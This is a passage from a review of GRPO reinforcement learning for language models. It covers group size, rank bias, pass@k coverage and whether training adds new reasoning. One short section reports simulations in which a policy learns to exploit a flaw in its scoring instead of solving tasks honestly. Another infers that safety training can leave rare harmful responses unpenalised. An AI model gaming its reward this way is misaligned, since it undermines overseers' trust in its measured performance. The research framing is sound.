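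The pattern resembles the tail-miss curve, but the formula doesn't fully explain it. Shifting probability from a rare correct method to a common one doesn't lower pass@256 on the same problem if the total probability of a correct answer rises. For the score to fall, correct answers must have become less likely on some test problems. This could happen if a method that was rare and unnecessary on the training problems was the only one that worked on some test problems.

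Plyusov and colleagues attribute the high pass@256 at a group size of 2 to slow policy change, since so many pairs give no learning signal. The accuracy figures make this explanation doubtful. Training with pairs raised pass@1 from 10.9 to 36.2, 96% of the gain from groups of 8, so the policy had clearly changed a great deal and still kept more of its rare solutions. The researchers also selected each model's best checkpoint by pass@1, so the models they compared may have trained for different lengths of time. They describe the sweep as a qualitative comparison and don't claim that the theory predicts where the low point falls.

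### When each prompt has only one correct answer

Plyusov and colleagues tested more directly whether training on some prompts can reduce coverage on others. They trained a small transformer, with about 3 million parameters, to solve mazes on a 17 × 17 grid. Only the shortest path counted as correct, so each maze had one correct response. The model first learned from example solutions and was then trained with reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps on a set of a million mazes. They tested it on a separate set of 256 mazes.

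When a prompt has only one correct response, there is no rare subset of correct responses to miss, and the tail-miss formula gives zero at every group size when t equals m. Yet under GRPO, pass@k on the test mazes often dropped early in training and recovered later. Each maze has only one correct path, so the drop can't have come from probability shifting between correct responses. Updates from the training mazes must have made the correct paths through other mazes less likely.

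By the end of training, extra attempts hardly helped. With groups of 128, the model solved 75.8% of the test mazes in one attempt and 76.9% in 256. With groups of 4, it solved 65.6% and 67.3%. For almost every maze, the model either found the path nearly every time or practically never did. Final pass@256 also didn't dip at medium group sizes, staying between 73% and 77% for every group size from 8 to 128. The maze test supports the idea that coverage can fall across prompts, but it doesn't reproduce the curve seen in Qwen2.5-7B.

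*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide computation in reinforcement learning, found that drawing more responses per prompt reduces interference between prompts. The tail-miss formula has no term for this interference because it describes one prompt at a time.

### Two responses or five hundred

Researchers disagree widely about the best group size. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that two responses are enough. In the paper's account, GRPO contrasts a group's average correct response with its average wrong one. A larger group only makes these averages less noisy, and putting more prompts in each batch reduces noise just as well.

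In their main experiments, groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, using an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. Their pass@32 scores test coverage more closely. Across five training set-ups and five benchmarks, groups of two scored higher in 14 of the 25 comparisons and lower in 11. The average difference was close to zero, but the results differed by model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with groups of two in eight of ten comparisons, which agrees with Plyusov and colleagues' sweep. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models did worse with groups of two more often than better, and one of them scored 46.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16.

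Wu and colleagues also answer the objection that pairs rarely contain a success on a hard prompt. Eight pairs drawn one after another, with an update after each, are at least as likely to contain a success as 16 responses drawn together, provided that the model's success rate never falls below its starting value. This assumption is reasonable for correct answers in general, but for a rare correct method it rules out the problem at issue, which is that a tail miss can lower the method's probability before the next pair is drawn. The argument also compares equal numbers of responses, whereas the runs with pairs drew an eighth as many. Even when a pair contains the rare method, training may not reinforce it. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, half of the rare successes would be paired with another success, and those pairs would provide no learning signal.

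The case for very large groups comes from *BroRL*. Liu, Lu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with groups of 16, and continued training it with groups of either 16 or 512. With groups of 16, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With groups of 512, it reached 62.6 after 98 hours and 63.0 after 174. Scores on code and logic-style puzzles followed the same pattern.

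Part of this advantage came from using the processors more efficiently, since generating many responses to the same prompt nearly doubled the number of responses per second. Responses in a large group were also less likely to all receive the same reward, so 62% of responses survived dynamic sampling, compared with 41% for groups of 16. The two runs differed in more than group size, because the large-group run used a quarter as many prompts per step and a higher learning rate.

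At equal training compute, pass@1 rose by 0.33 percentage points, measured on more than 10,000 test results. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that this gain is highly statistically significant and consider it meaningful for a model that had already trained so long. They didn't test group sizes between 16 and 512, so their results can't show whether coverage dips in that range. Neither group size helped on a few benchmarks, and they suggest that 512 responses may be too few for some of the hardest problems.

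Much of the disagreement is about which group size raises accuracy with the least compute, and that depends on the compute budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the most efficient number of responses per problem grows with the available compute and then levels off. Neither side's main results measure rare correct methods. Plyusov and colleagues' explanation is that small groups preserve these methods because they often produce no update, while very large groups preserve them by sampling them. This is compatible with both sets of results, but the evidence for it on a language model is one sweep of group sizes that stops at 32, well below the range where the formula predicts good coverage of a behaviour with t = 0.01.

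Larger groups can also reduce variety when training rewards deviation. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports a creative writing test of a GRPO variant with this kind of reward. As the group size grew from 8 to 64, measured deviation rose steadily, but the diversity of the responses fell, and so did their Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct outputs a set contains. Deviation can rise while diversity falls if the responses all become unusual in the same way. The tail-miss analysis doesn't cover this case because it assumes rewards of 0 or 1.

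### Harmful responses that safety training never samples

The same update rule applies to a rare response that developers want to remove. None of these experiments trained a model to avoid harmful responses, so what follows is an inference from the simplified model.

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and safety training rewards every harmless response equally. As with an equally rare success, only about one in 625 groups of 16 responses contains the harmful one. Training penalises the harmful response strongly in that group, but the other groups don't change its probability because all their responses earn the same reward.

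If the reward also measures helpfulness, most groups will be mixed, but a harmful response outside the group still gets no direct penalty. The update has the same effect on it as on an equally rare, excellent response that wasn't sampled. In the first three-response example, normalisation cut the rare correct response to 27% of its starting probability, and it would cut an unsampled harmful response by the same factor. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall to about 1 in 37,000, still around 27 harmful responses in a million attempts. On a prompt where most responses score badly, the harmful response could at first become more likely, as the rare response did in the harder example.

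A real language model differs from the simplified model in ways that could help or hurt. Its responses share tokens, so a harmful response missing from the group may begin exactly like a harmless one in it. An update in favour of the harmless response then raises the probability of the shared opening and lowers that of the token where the harmful response branches off. The model's parameters also connect different prompts, so penalties for harmful responses that training sampled may suppress similar ones it never sampled. Developers presumably rely on this. But the maze results show that effects between prompts can also be harmful, because they made correct answers less likely for a time. The simplified model can't predict which effect would dominate, because its actions share nothing.

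Researchers could measure the effect without sampling a harmful response by computing the probability of a fixed set of known harmful responses before and after safety training, as Plyusov and colleagues did for rare correct solutions. This would show whether those texts had become less likely, though a model might still produce the same harmful content in other words.

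## Why rare successes can be sampled and still not be reinforced

A rare correct response can lose probability even after training has sampled and rewarded it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports this pattern in a model that proves theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs can be checked by software. The checker accepts only complete, correct proofs, so the rare successes in this experiment are real.

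### Rank bias in theorem proving

He and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model trained on example proofs but not yet with reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 problems, sampling 32 proofs for each and skipping groups whose proofs all received the same reward. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16. The gain shrank as k grew further, and at the largest values, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the model they started from.

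To find out why, He et al. examined the proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems. They ranked each group's 32 proofs by probability under the base model and checked whether each correct proof had become more likely by the end of training. The uplift rate for a rank is the share of correct proofs at that rank that became more likely. Correct proofs that started out likely gained probability more often than unlikely ones, and the least likely almost never did. They call this rank bias. They used ranks and a yes-or-no measure because the ratios of final to starting probability varied greatly.

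The uplift rate reflects the whole training run, not a single update. The first 800 problems made up a twelfth of the run, and the model then trained on about 8,800 others. A rare proof from those first problems could have become more likely at first and less likely later. The uplift rate also depends on the probability of a proof's exact text, which falls with length, so the lowest-ranked proofs were probably longer than the others as well as more unusual.

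### Which solutions raise pass@k

He et al. argue that gains in pass@k at large k must come from rare solutions. They assume that training raises the probability of each success by the full clipping limit of 20%, so the chance of solving a problem in one attempt goes from p to 1.2p. Pass@k then rises from 1 − (1 − p)^k to 1 − (1 − 1.2p)^k. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Starting p | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@32 | Gain in pass@512 |
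|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 128 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 512 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

For large k, the gain is greatest when p is close to 1/k. If p is much higher, the model already succeeds at least once in almost every set of k attempts, and if p is much lower, it still almost always fails all k attempts.

In this calculation, p is the chance of solving a problem by any proof, whereas rank bias concerns individual proofs. As with tail misses, losing a rare proof lowers pass@k only if it also makes the model less likely to find rare proofs for problems where the common kinds fail.

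A small experiment in the same paper shows how that could happen. He et al. trained a two-layer network to choose among 128 actions, each of which earned a reward if its score in the current situation passed a threshold. They trained the network at a low threshold, which many actions passed, and tested it at higher ones, which few did. During training, an action that could pass a high threshold earned the same reward as one that passed only the low threshold. Pass@32 improved at the training threshold and fell at the higher ones. The network also showed rank bias, so this bias isn't limited to Lean or to language models.

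### Gradient steps and clipping

Rank bias is puzzling because GRPO's objective doesn't directly favour likely responses. Two successes in the same group have the same advantage, and each one's contribution to the objective depends on the proportional increase in its probability. Raising one response's probability from 0.1 to 0.12 counts as much as raising another's from 0.001 to 0.0012, although the second increase is only a hundredth as large. He and colleagues therefore suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into changes in the model's parameters. They don't identify which property is responsible, and their experiments vary the reward, the KL penalty and the number of gradient steps, but not the optimiser itself.

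Taking more gradient steps on each batch reduced the problem. Before the first step, every ratio of current to sampling probability is 1, so clipping has no effect. If the ratios for likely successes rise fastest, they reach the limit of 1.2 first, and those successes stop contributing to the gradient. Later steps on the same batch then reinforce the successes still below the limit, mostly the unlikely ones. Splitting a batch into mini-batches, as DeepSeek-R1's training did, doesn't have the same effect, because each response gets only one step.

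When He and colleagues made two or three passes over each batch instead of one, likely proofs still gained probability more often than unlikely ones. But training reinforced proofs more strongly overall, so many unlikely proofs gained probability too, and pass@k improved at large k. The model also produced a greater variety of proofs. These runs used a stronger KL penalty than the original run, so the researchers also tried the stronger penalty with a single pass. This kept pass@k from falling below the base model's but hardly raised it above that level, and the unlikely proofs still didn't gain probability.

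Going from one pass to three lengthened a training step from about 190 seconds to 330, since sampling and checking a batch took about 120 seconds and each pass about 70. With four passes, training became unstable. He et al. prefer to give unlikely successes a larger reward. They also caution that models which reason at length may behave differently from their prover, whose proofs almost all fitted within 512 tokens.

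*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) treats clipping as a cause of concentration rather than a remedy. It proposes that GRPO makes models more certain of their responses, including wrong ones, because clipping favours increases in probability, the KL penalty mostly restores probabilities toward the reference model, and every token in a response gets the same credit. Clipping can't explain He and colleagues' original result, because it has no effect when each batch gets a single gradient step. The KL penalty isn't necessary for concentration, since other researchers found a similar effect without it. Shared credit remains a possible cause, though it doesn't by itself explain why likely successes gain more than unlikely ones.

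### When an early lead feeds on itself

Likely responses can also pull ahead simply because the policy samples them more often. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a softmax policy that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. On average, each update changes an action's logit by

learning rate × probability × (reward − average reward)

The two best actions have equal advantages, so the more likely one gets the larger increase. That widens its lead, and the next increase is even larger. Geodesic proves that under continuous updates the ratio between the two actions' probabilities keeps growing, and credits the first proof to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026).

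The same process can make a rewarded response less likely. Suppose that in a group of 16, 13 responses use a common correct method, one uses a rare correct method and two give the same wrong answer. Each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and each failure −2.65. In the simplified policy of the previous section, the common method's logit rises by 13 × 0.38, or 4.9 units, the rare method's rises by 0.38 and the wrong answer's falls by 5.3. If the policy's probabilities match the shares in the group, the average logit change, weighted by probability, is a rise of 3.4 units. The rare method's logit rises by less than this, so its probability falls even though it earned the full reward.

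If, on a harder prompt, three samples succeeded by the common method, one succeeded by the rare method and 12 failed, both methods would become more likely. But the common method's proportional gain would be about 1.6 times as fast.

This may explain rank bias without relying on the optimiser. The argument by He and colleagues about the objective assumes that training can raise the probability of each successful response independently, but responses to a prompt compete for probability. Many of their proofs were presumably different texts, so the example applies only loosely. Still, if most successful proofs in a group share a step that the unusual one lacks, training on them reinforces that step and makes the alternative less likely.

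Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tested the role of sampling in a policy with 50 actions, two of them correct and one of those initially more likely than the other. Supervised training on both correct actions made them equally likely after ten steps, whereas reinforcement learning favoured the one that was initially more likely. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the probability factor in the average update, and say that unlikely responses receive updates that are both small and infrequent. For GRPO's first step on a batch, this explanation counts the probability factor twice, because a rare success is sampled less often but, once sampled, gets the same advantage as any other success in its group.

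They found similar effects when training three language models with GRPO, with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. As training went on, the models increasingly produced responses that were already likely under the base model. Correct responses sampled from the base model became less likely. Accuracy rose on problems where the base model's correct solutions had been likely, and fell on problems where they had been unlikely.

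Nguyen and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect, which operates both within and between problems. Updates from problems the model often solves can make correct answers to other problems less likely, as in the maze experiment, and those problems then provide even less training signal. Clipping does little to prevent this because it limits changes only for responses in the batch. As training continued, the researchers found more and more changes beyond the clipping limit for responses outside the batch. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B. When the base model's few successes came mostly from a few problems, ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated on those problems.

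One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples is less convincing as evidence that a method benefits from being more common at the start. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in words, and training almost eliminated the code. This hurt results on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate. But reasoning in words had been more accurate on the training problems, so its higher reward would have made it more common even without a head start.

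### Competition between correct strategies

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, describe how correct strategies compete in more detail. They group responses to a prompt into strategies and follow each correct strategy's share of all correct responses. If that share is y, it changes at a rate proportional to

y × (y − sum of all squared shares)

If three strategies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of the squared shares is 0.38. Only the first strategy's share is above that level, so it grows while the other two shrink, even though all three strategies earn the same reward. Barring exact ties, the strategy that starts with the largest share eventually takes over. These shifts slow when the model solves a prompt almost always or almost never. By contrast, training penalises the most common wrong answers most, which evens out their shares.

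Rad and colleagues tested this on two language models, with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. They clustered responses by text similarity and counted the clusters of correct ones. GRPO reduced the average number of correct clusters per prompt from 3.36 to 1.45 for a 14-billion-parameter base model, and from 2.35 to 1.97 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy rose in both cases, which should have increased the number of clusters by providing more correct responses.

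The sum of squared shares, which equals 1 when a single cluster contains every correct response, rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for the larger model but only from 0.80 to 0.84 for the smaller one. These averages support the prediction that correct responses become more concentrated. They don't show that the largest cluster at the start was usually still the largest at the end, and textual similarity is only a rough guide to whether two solutions use the same method.

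### Where the explanations disagree

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) predicts that if training samples every correct response, their probabilities all rise in proportion to their starting values. The ratio between a common and a rare success would then stay the same, whereas in Geodesic's and Rad and colleagues' models it keeps growing. On this account, rare successes fall behind because training is less likely to sample them. He and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation, because every proof in their comparison had been sampled and the unlikely ones still gained probability less often. Later updates from other problems could have produced part of that difference.

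Repeated gradient steps help, but this doesn't show whether the optimiser or sampling frequency causes rank bias. In both accounts, likely responses become more probable first and reach the clipping limit, so later steps act on the others. Giving rare successes extra reward, which He and colleagues and Rad and colleagues both tried, would also offset the bias whatever its cause. A more direct test would keep the sampled responses fixed, change the optimiser and measure the uplift rate after a single update.

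Researchers also disagree about the effect of penalising wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it mainly raises the probability of whichever response is already most likely, even if that response is also wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, when models were trained on successes and failures separately, rewarding correct responses improved pass@1 but hurt pass@k at large k, while penalising wrong ones improved pass@k across the whole range. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a method from that paper that gives more weight to penalties, accuracy began to fall before 300 steps. Penalties may therefore preserve coverage better than rewards do, but relying on them heavily can make long training runs unstable.

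Chance may also affect which behaviour becomes dominant. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the behaviour that starts ahead stays ahead because the equations leave out sampling noise. Geodesic simulated training with finite groups, giving the two best actions equal starting probabilities, and different runs ended with very different policies, especially when groups were small and the learning rate was high. Once one action had appeared more often by chance, later updates tended to extend its lead. A rare behaviour could also become dominant this way, but it would need an unlikely run of early samples.

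The starting lead matters less when rewards differ. Geodesic also modelled a choice between solving a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which always works. When the exploit was rare enough at the start, the policy first learned to solve the task honestly, then switched to the exploit if training continued long enough. With finite groups, some runs found the exploit early even from starting points that had seemed safe.

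Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove that language models behave the same way. Its post describes one relevant experiment, in which *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* fine-tuned language models to act as mixtures of different policies and then applied reinforcement learning. The results resembled those of the simulations, but the starting mixtures were artificial. Geodesic proposes a more natural test in which researchers would give a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, vary how often the habit appears before training, and measure how often it still appears afterwards.

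## Coverage measured before and after training

If training sharpens a model, it should solve more problems on the first attempt, while the number it can solve in many attempts stays level or falls. Researchers test this by sampling many responses from a model before and after training and comparing the pass@k curves. Most of these studies find sharpening, at least in mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether longer or different training can also add solutions the base model lacked.

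### Estimating pass@k, and why curves cross

Chen and colleagues' method of estimating pass@k, described in the first section, can be written as a formula. If c of n sampled responses are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 4 correct responses out of 200, this gives a pass@50 of 68.7%. Putting the observed success rate of 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 63.6%. Evaluators then average the estimates over all problems in a benchmark.

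The estimate becomes less reliable as k approaches n. When k equals n, only one selection is possible, so a single correct response makes the problem count as fully solved. If one of 1,024 sampled responses is correct, the estimate is 0.1% at k = 1, 50% at k = 512 and 100% at k = 1,024.

On a single problem, two pass@k curves can't cross, because the model more likely to solve it in one attempt has the higher pass@k at every k. The curves can cross when pass@k is averaged over problems. Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.02, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.002.

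| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 93% | 100% |
| Trained model | 40% | 51% | 59% | 93% |

The trained model falls behind at k = 9, but the gap closes at very large k. The trained model can still solve the hard problem, but it needs about ten times as many attempts.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, it mainly used GRPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It tested these on six benchmarks, drawing 128 responses per problem on most and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions.

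The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The theorem prover described in the previous section shows a similar crossing. The curves were similar for programming and visual reasoning, though training for those tasks started from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

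Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with groups of 8, and followed it over time. The table shows its scores on 821 held-out mathematics problems.

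| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. In this run, stopping early would have avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

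A comparison of six algorithms gave little sign that group sampling narrows a model's coverage more than other methods do. Pass@256 on the same problems was 68.3 for GRPO at its 150-step checkpoint and 69.2 for PPO, which gets its baseline from a critic. The other four algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, so it didn't preserve coverage here. Raising the trained model's temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's improved its coverage a little, but the base model still did better.

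Yue and colleagues conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. Their coverage results support a weaker claim, that these training runs made few new problems solvable within about a thousand attempts. As evidence for the stronger claim, they show that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked only two AIME problems. They also tested a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new capability when training adds it.

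A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The test used 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model solved 23.5% of them in one sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from more reliable formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

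### The same rewards with a different optimiser

Narrowing could come from the rewards or from how GRPO uses them. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies trained on the same rewards. Evolution strategies add random noise to the model's parameters, score each altered copy, and move the parameters toward the alterations that scored well. The researchers matched the two methods for computation, using 32 altered copies for evolution strategies and groups of 8 for GRPO.

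The theoretical argument is that altered copies of a model differ in which problems they can solve. If one copy never solves a problem and another solves it 40% of the time, one response from each has a 40% chance of including a success. Two responses from a single model that succeeds 20% of the time have only a 36% chance. This advantage comes from sampling across different copies, and the single model that training produces keeps it only under further conditions.

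Three models were trained on school-level word problems and a fourth on harder mathematics. The table gives scores averaged over six varied tasks for the first three models and over four mathematics benchmarks for the fourth.

| Starting model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
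| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Pass@1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 comparisons for the first three models. Five of the six tasks weren't in the training data, so most of these losses were on problems unlike those used in training. The fourth model's gain is too small to count as an exception. Its average over four benchmarks rose by 0.6 because it solved one more of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, but its pass@32 fell on the largest benchmark.

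Evolution strategies kept more coverage but improved single-attempt accuracy less, and slightly lowered it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of their advantage at k = 32 may therefore come from changing the model's behaviour less. For the Llama model, however, single-attempt accuracy and coverage at k = 32 both rose by 1.8 points, so the same rewards can improve accuracy without reducing coverage. Ba and colleagues measured coverage only up to k = 32, below the range where many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed.

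### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score better just by answering within the token budget, the maximum length evaluators set for each response. A response that reaches this limit without an answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of the gain in pass@1 comes from this effect. The study covers 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from models that already reasoned at length, a type that Yue and colleagues had mostly left out.

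Yang's calculation starts from the fact that pass@1 equals the share of responses that finish, multiplied by the share of finished responses that are correct. A change in pass@1 then splits into

- finishing = change in the finishing rate × the trained model's accuracy on finished responses
- reliability = the base model's finishing rate × change in that accuracy

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 42% to 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points come from finishing more responses and only 3 from getting more of the finished ones right.

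Yang separately counts reach, the gain from newly solved problems. Reach is the trained model's total score on problems where the base model finished all eight responses and got them all wrong, minus the base model's total score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction matters because eight attempts often miss a solution the model can find. If both models solve a problem 10% of the time, there is a 49% chance that exactly one of them will solve it in eight attempts.

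With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score. Yang selected the problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. At the budgets used in training, reliability added an average of 2.6 points on 300 physics problems, finishing added 1.7 and reach added 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets.

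Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The study drew further responses for 121 of them. The base model solved 87 of these when given 56 more attempts. In another 22, the difference disappeared when both models answered again, and in 9 it was due to the form of the answer. The remaining three held up, and a reading of the other 23 cases found two more, so 5 of the 144 cases held up in total.

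However, Yang's definition of reach favours this conclusion. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one response unfinished, the trained model's success counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most models, and about a third for those whose base models often ran out of tokens. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved only 8% of what the trained models solved on these problems in the first group, and 44% in the second. Counting these problems as unsolved by the base model would raise reach above two points for only one model, ProRL v2, where it would be 6.7.

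### The case that training adds new solutions

ProRL v2 belongs to a line of work that trains models for much longer than usual. *ProRL* (2025), the best-known paper claiming that reinforcement learning can find new solutions, used a KL penalty and periodic resets to keep training stable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and describes ProRL as reporting reasoning that sampling the base model didn't produce. The largest gains were on problems where the base model had done worst.

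*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes the prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the researchers restarted the optimiser and replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the KL penalty would not keep pulling the policy towards an outdated model. They report improvements in pass@1 of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Pass@1 can't show whether the solutions were new, but the larger gain on logic puzzles could include more new capability than the gain in mathematics.

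Training could also plausibly produce solutions that the base model practically never finds, just by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.4. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the hard problem 35% of the time, even though no group ever contained a solution to it.

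Other experiments are consistent with this view. In the maze experiment described earlier, pass@k often fell early in training and later recovered, so a study that stops after a few hundred steps may measure pass@k at its lowest point. In the group-size sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, training with groups of two and four also raised pass@256 in mathematics above the base model's.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the clearest gain at large k. They drew 256 responses to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions for 20 problems near the limit of the original model's ability, half of them just beyond it. The researchers trained the original model briefly on these solutions, then applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three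 times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model widens coverage. It suggests that GRPO can build on new solutions once the model can produce a few of them. It isn't evidence that GRPO can discover such solutions alone, because the new reasoning came partly from a teacher.

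### What the disagreement turns on

Whether a capability counts as new depends on k, the number of attempts. In the ten-step example, the base model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so a study with that limit would almost certainly count the trained model's success as a newly solved problem. With 30,000 attempts, the base model would have a 95% chance, and the same success would look like sharpening. The two sides can therefore agree on how training changed the probabilities and still disagree about whether the capability is new.

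The base model's starting success rate also matters. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so training can raise its coverage on that benchmark by at most four percentage points, but coverage could fall much further. Prolonged training seems to help most on tasks where the base model is weak at first, such as unfamiliar puzzles, while most tests of sharpening use mathematics and programming.

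Yang's results don't settle how the length of training affects reach. Across 16 models, the number of training steps barely predicted reach, but the models also differed in their data and algorithms. ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps, accounted for two of the five confirmed new solutions. In a separate small experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it didn't improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out set. New solutions of the ten-step kind depend on improvement spreading between problems. That didn't happen here, though the experiment was far shorter than ProRL's training.

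### Weaknesses of the measure

Lucky guesses make coverage look better than it is at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school-level word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. After removing easily guessed AIME problems, they found it for 5 out of 6 for the base model, excluding one ambiguous case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. Guessing doesn't explain the crossing on these problems, but the samples are small. Programming results are less affected by lucky guesses because a random program almost never passes a full set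 of tests.

Some researchers instead count a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are valid. Tu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often looks better under this measure than under answer-only scoring. Answer-only scoring counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning, and a base model has many chances to produce one when k is large. However, checking the reasoning of so many responses can introduce other errors.

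Differences of a few points on small benchmarks may also be noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and repeating a test with a different random seed can change which problems a model solves. When Tu and colleagues reran several released models under standardised conditions, one model's AIME score differed from its published score by 7.9 points and another's by 6.1. They attribute such gaps partly to differences in prompts, sampling settings and test versions, and partly to comparisons that give the trained model more attempts than the base model.

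Contaminated tests are harder to correct for. If a base model saw a test problem and its answer in pretraining, drawing many samples may produce the memorised answer, which would count as coverage of reasoning. Later training could then appear to destroy a capability when it had only made a memorised answer less likely. New problems are the best protection, and Yang's competition set includes some released after every model in the study.

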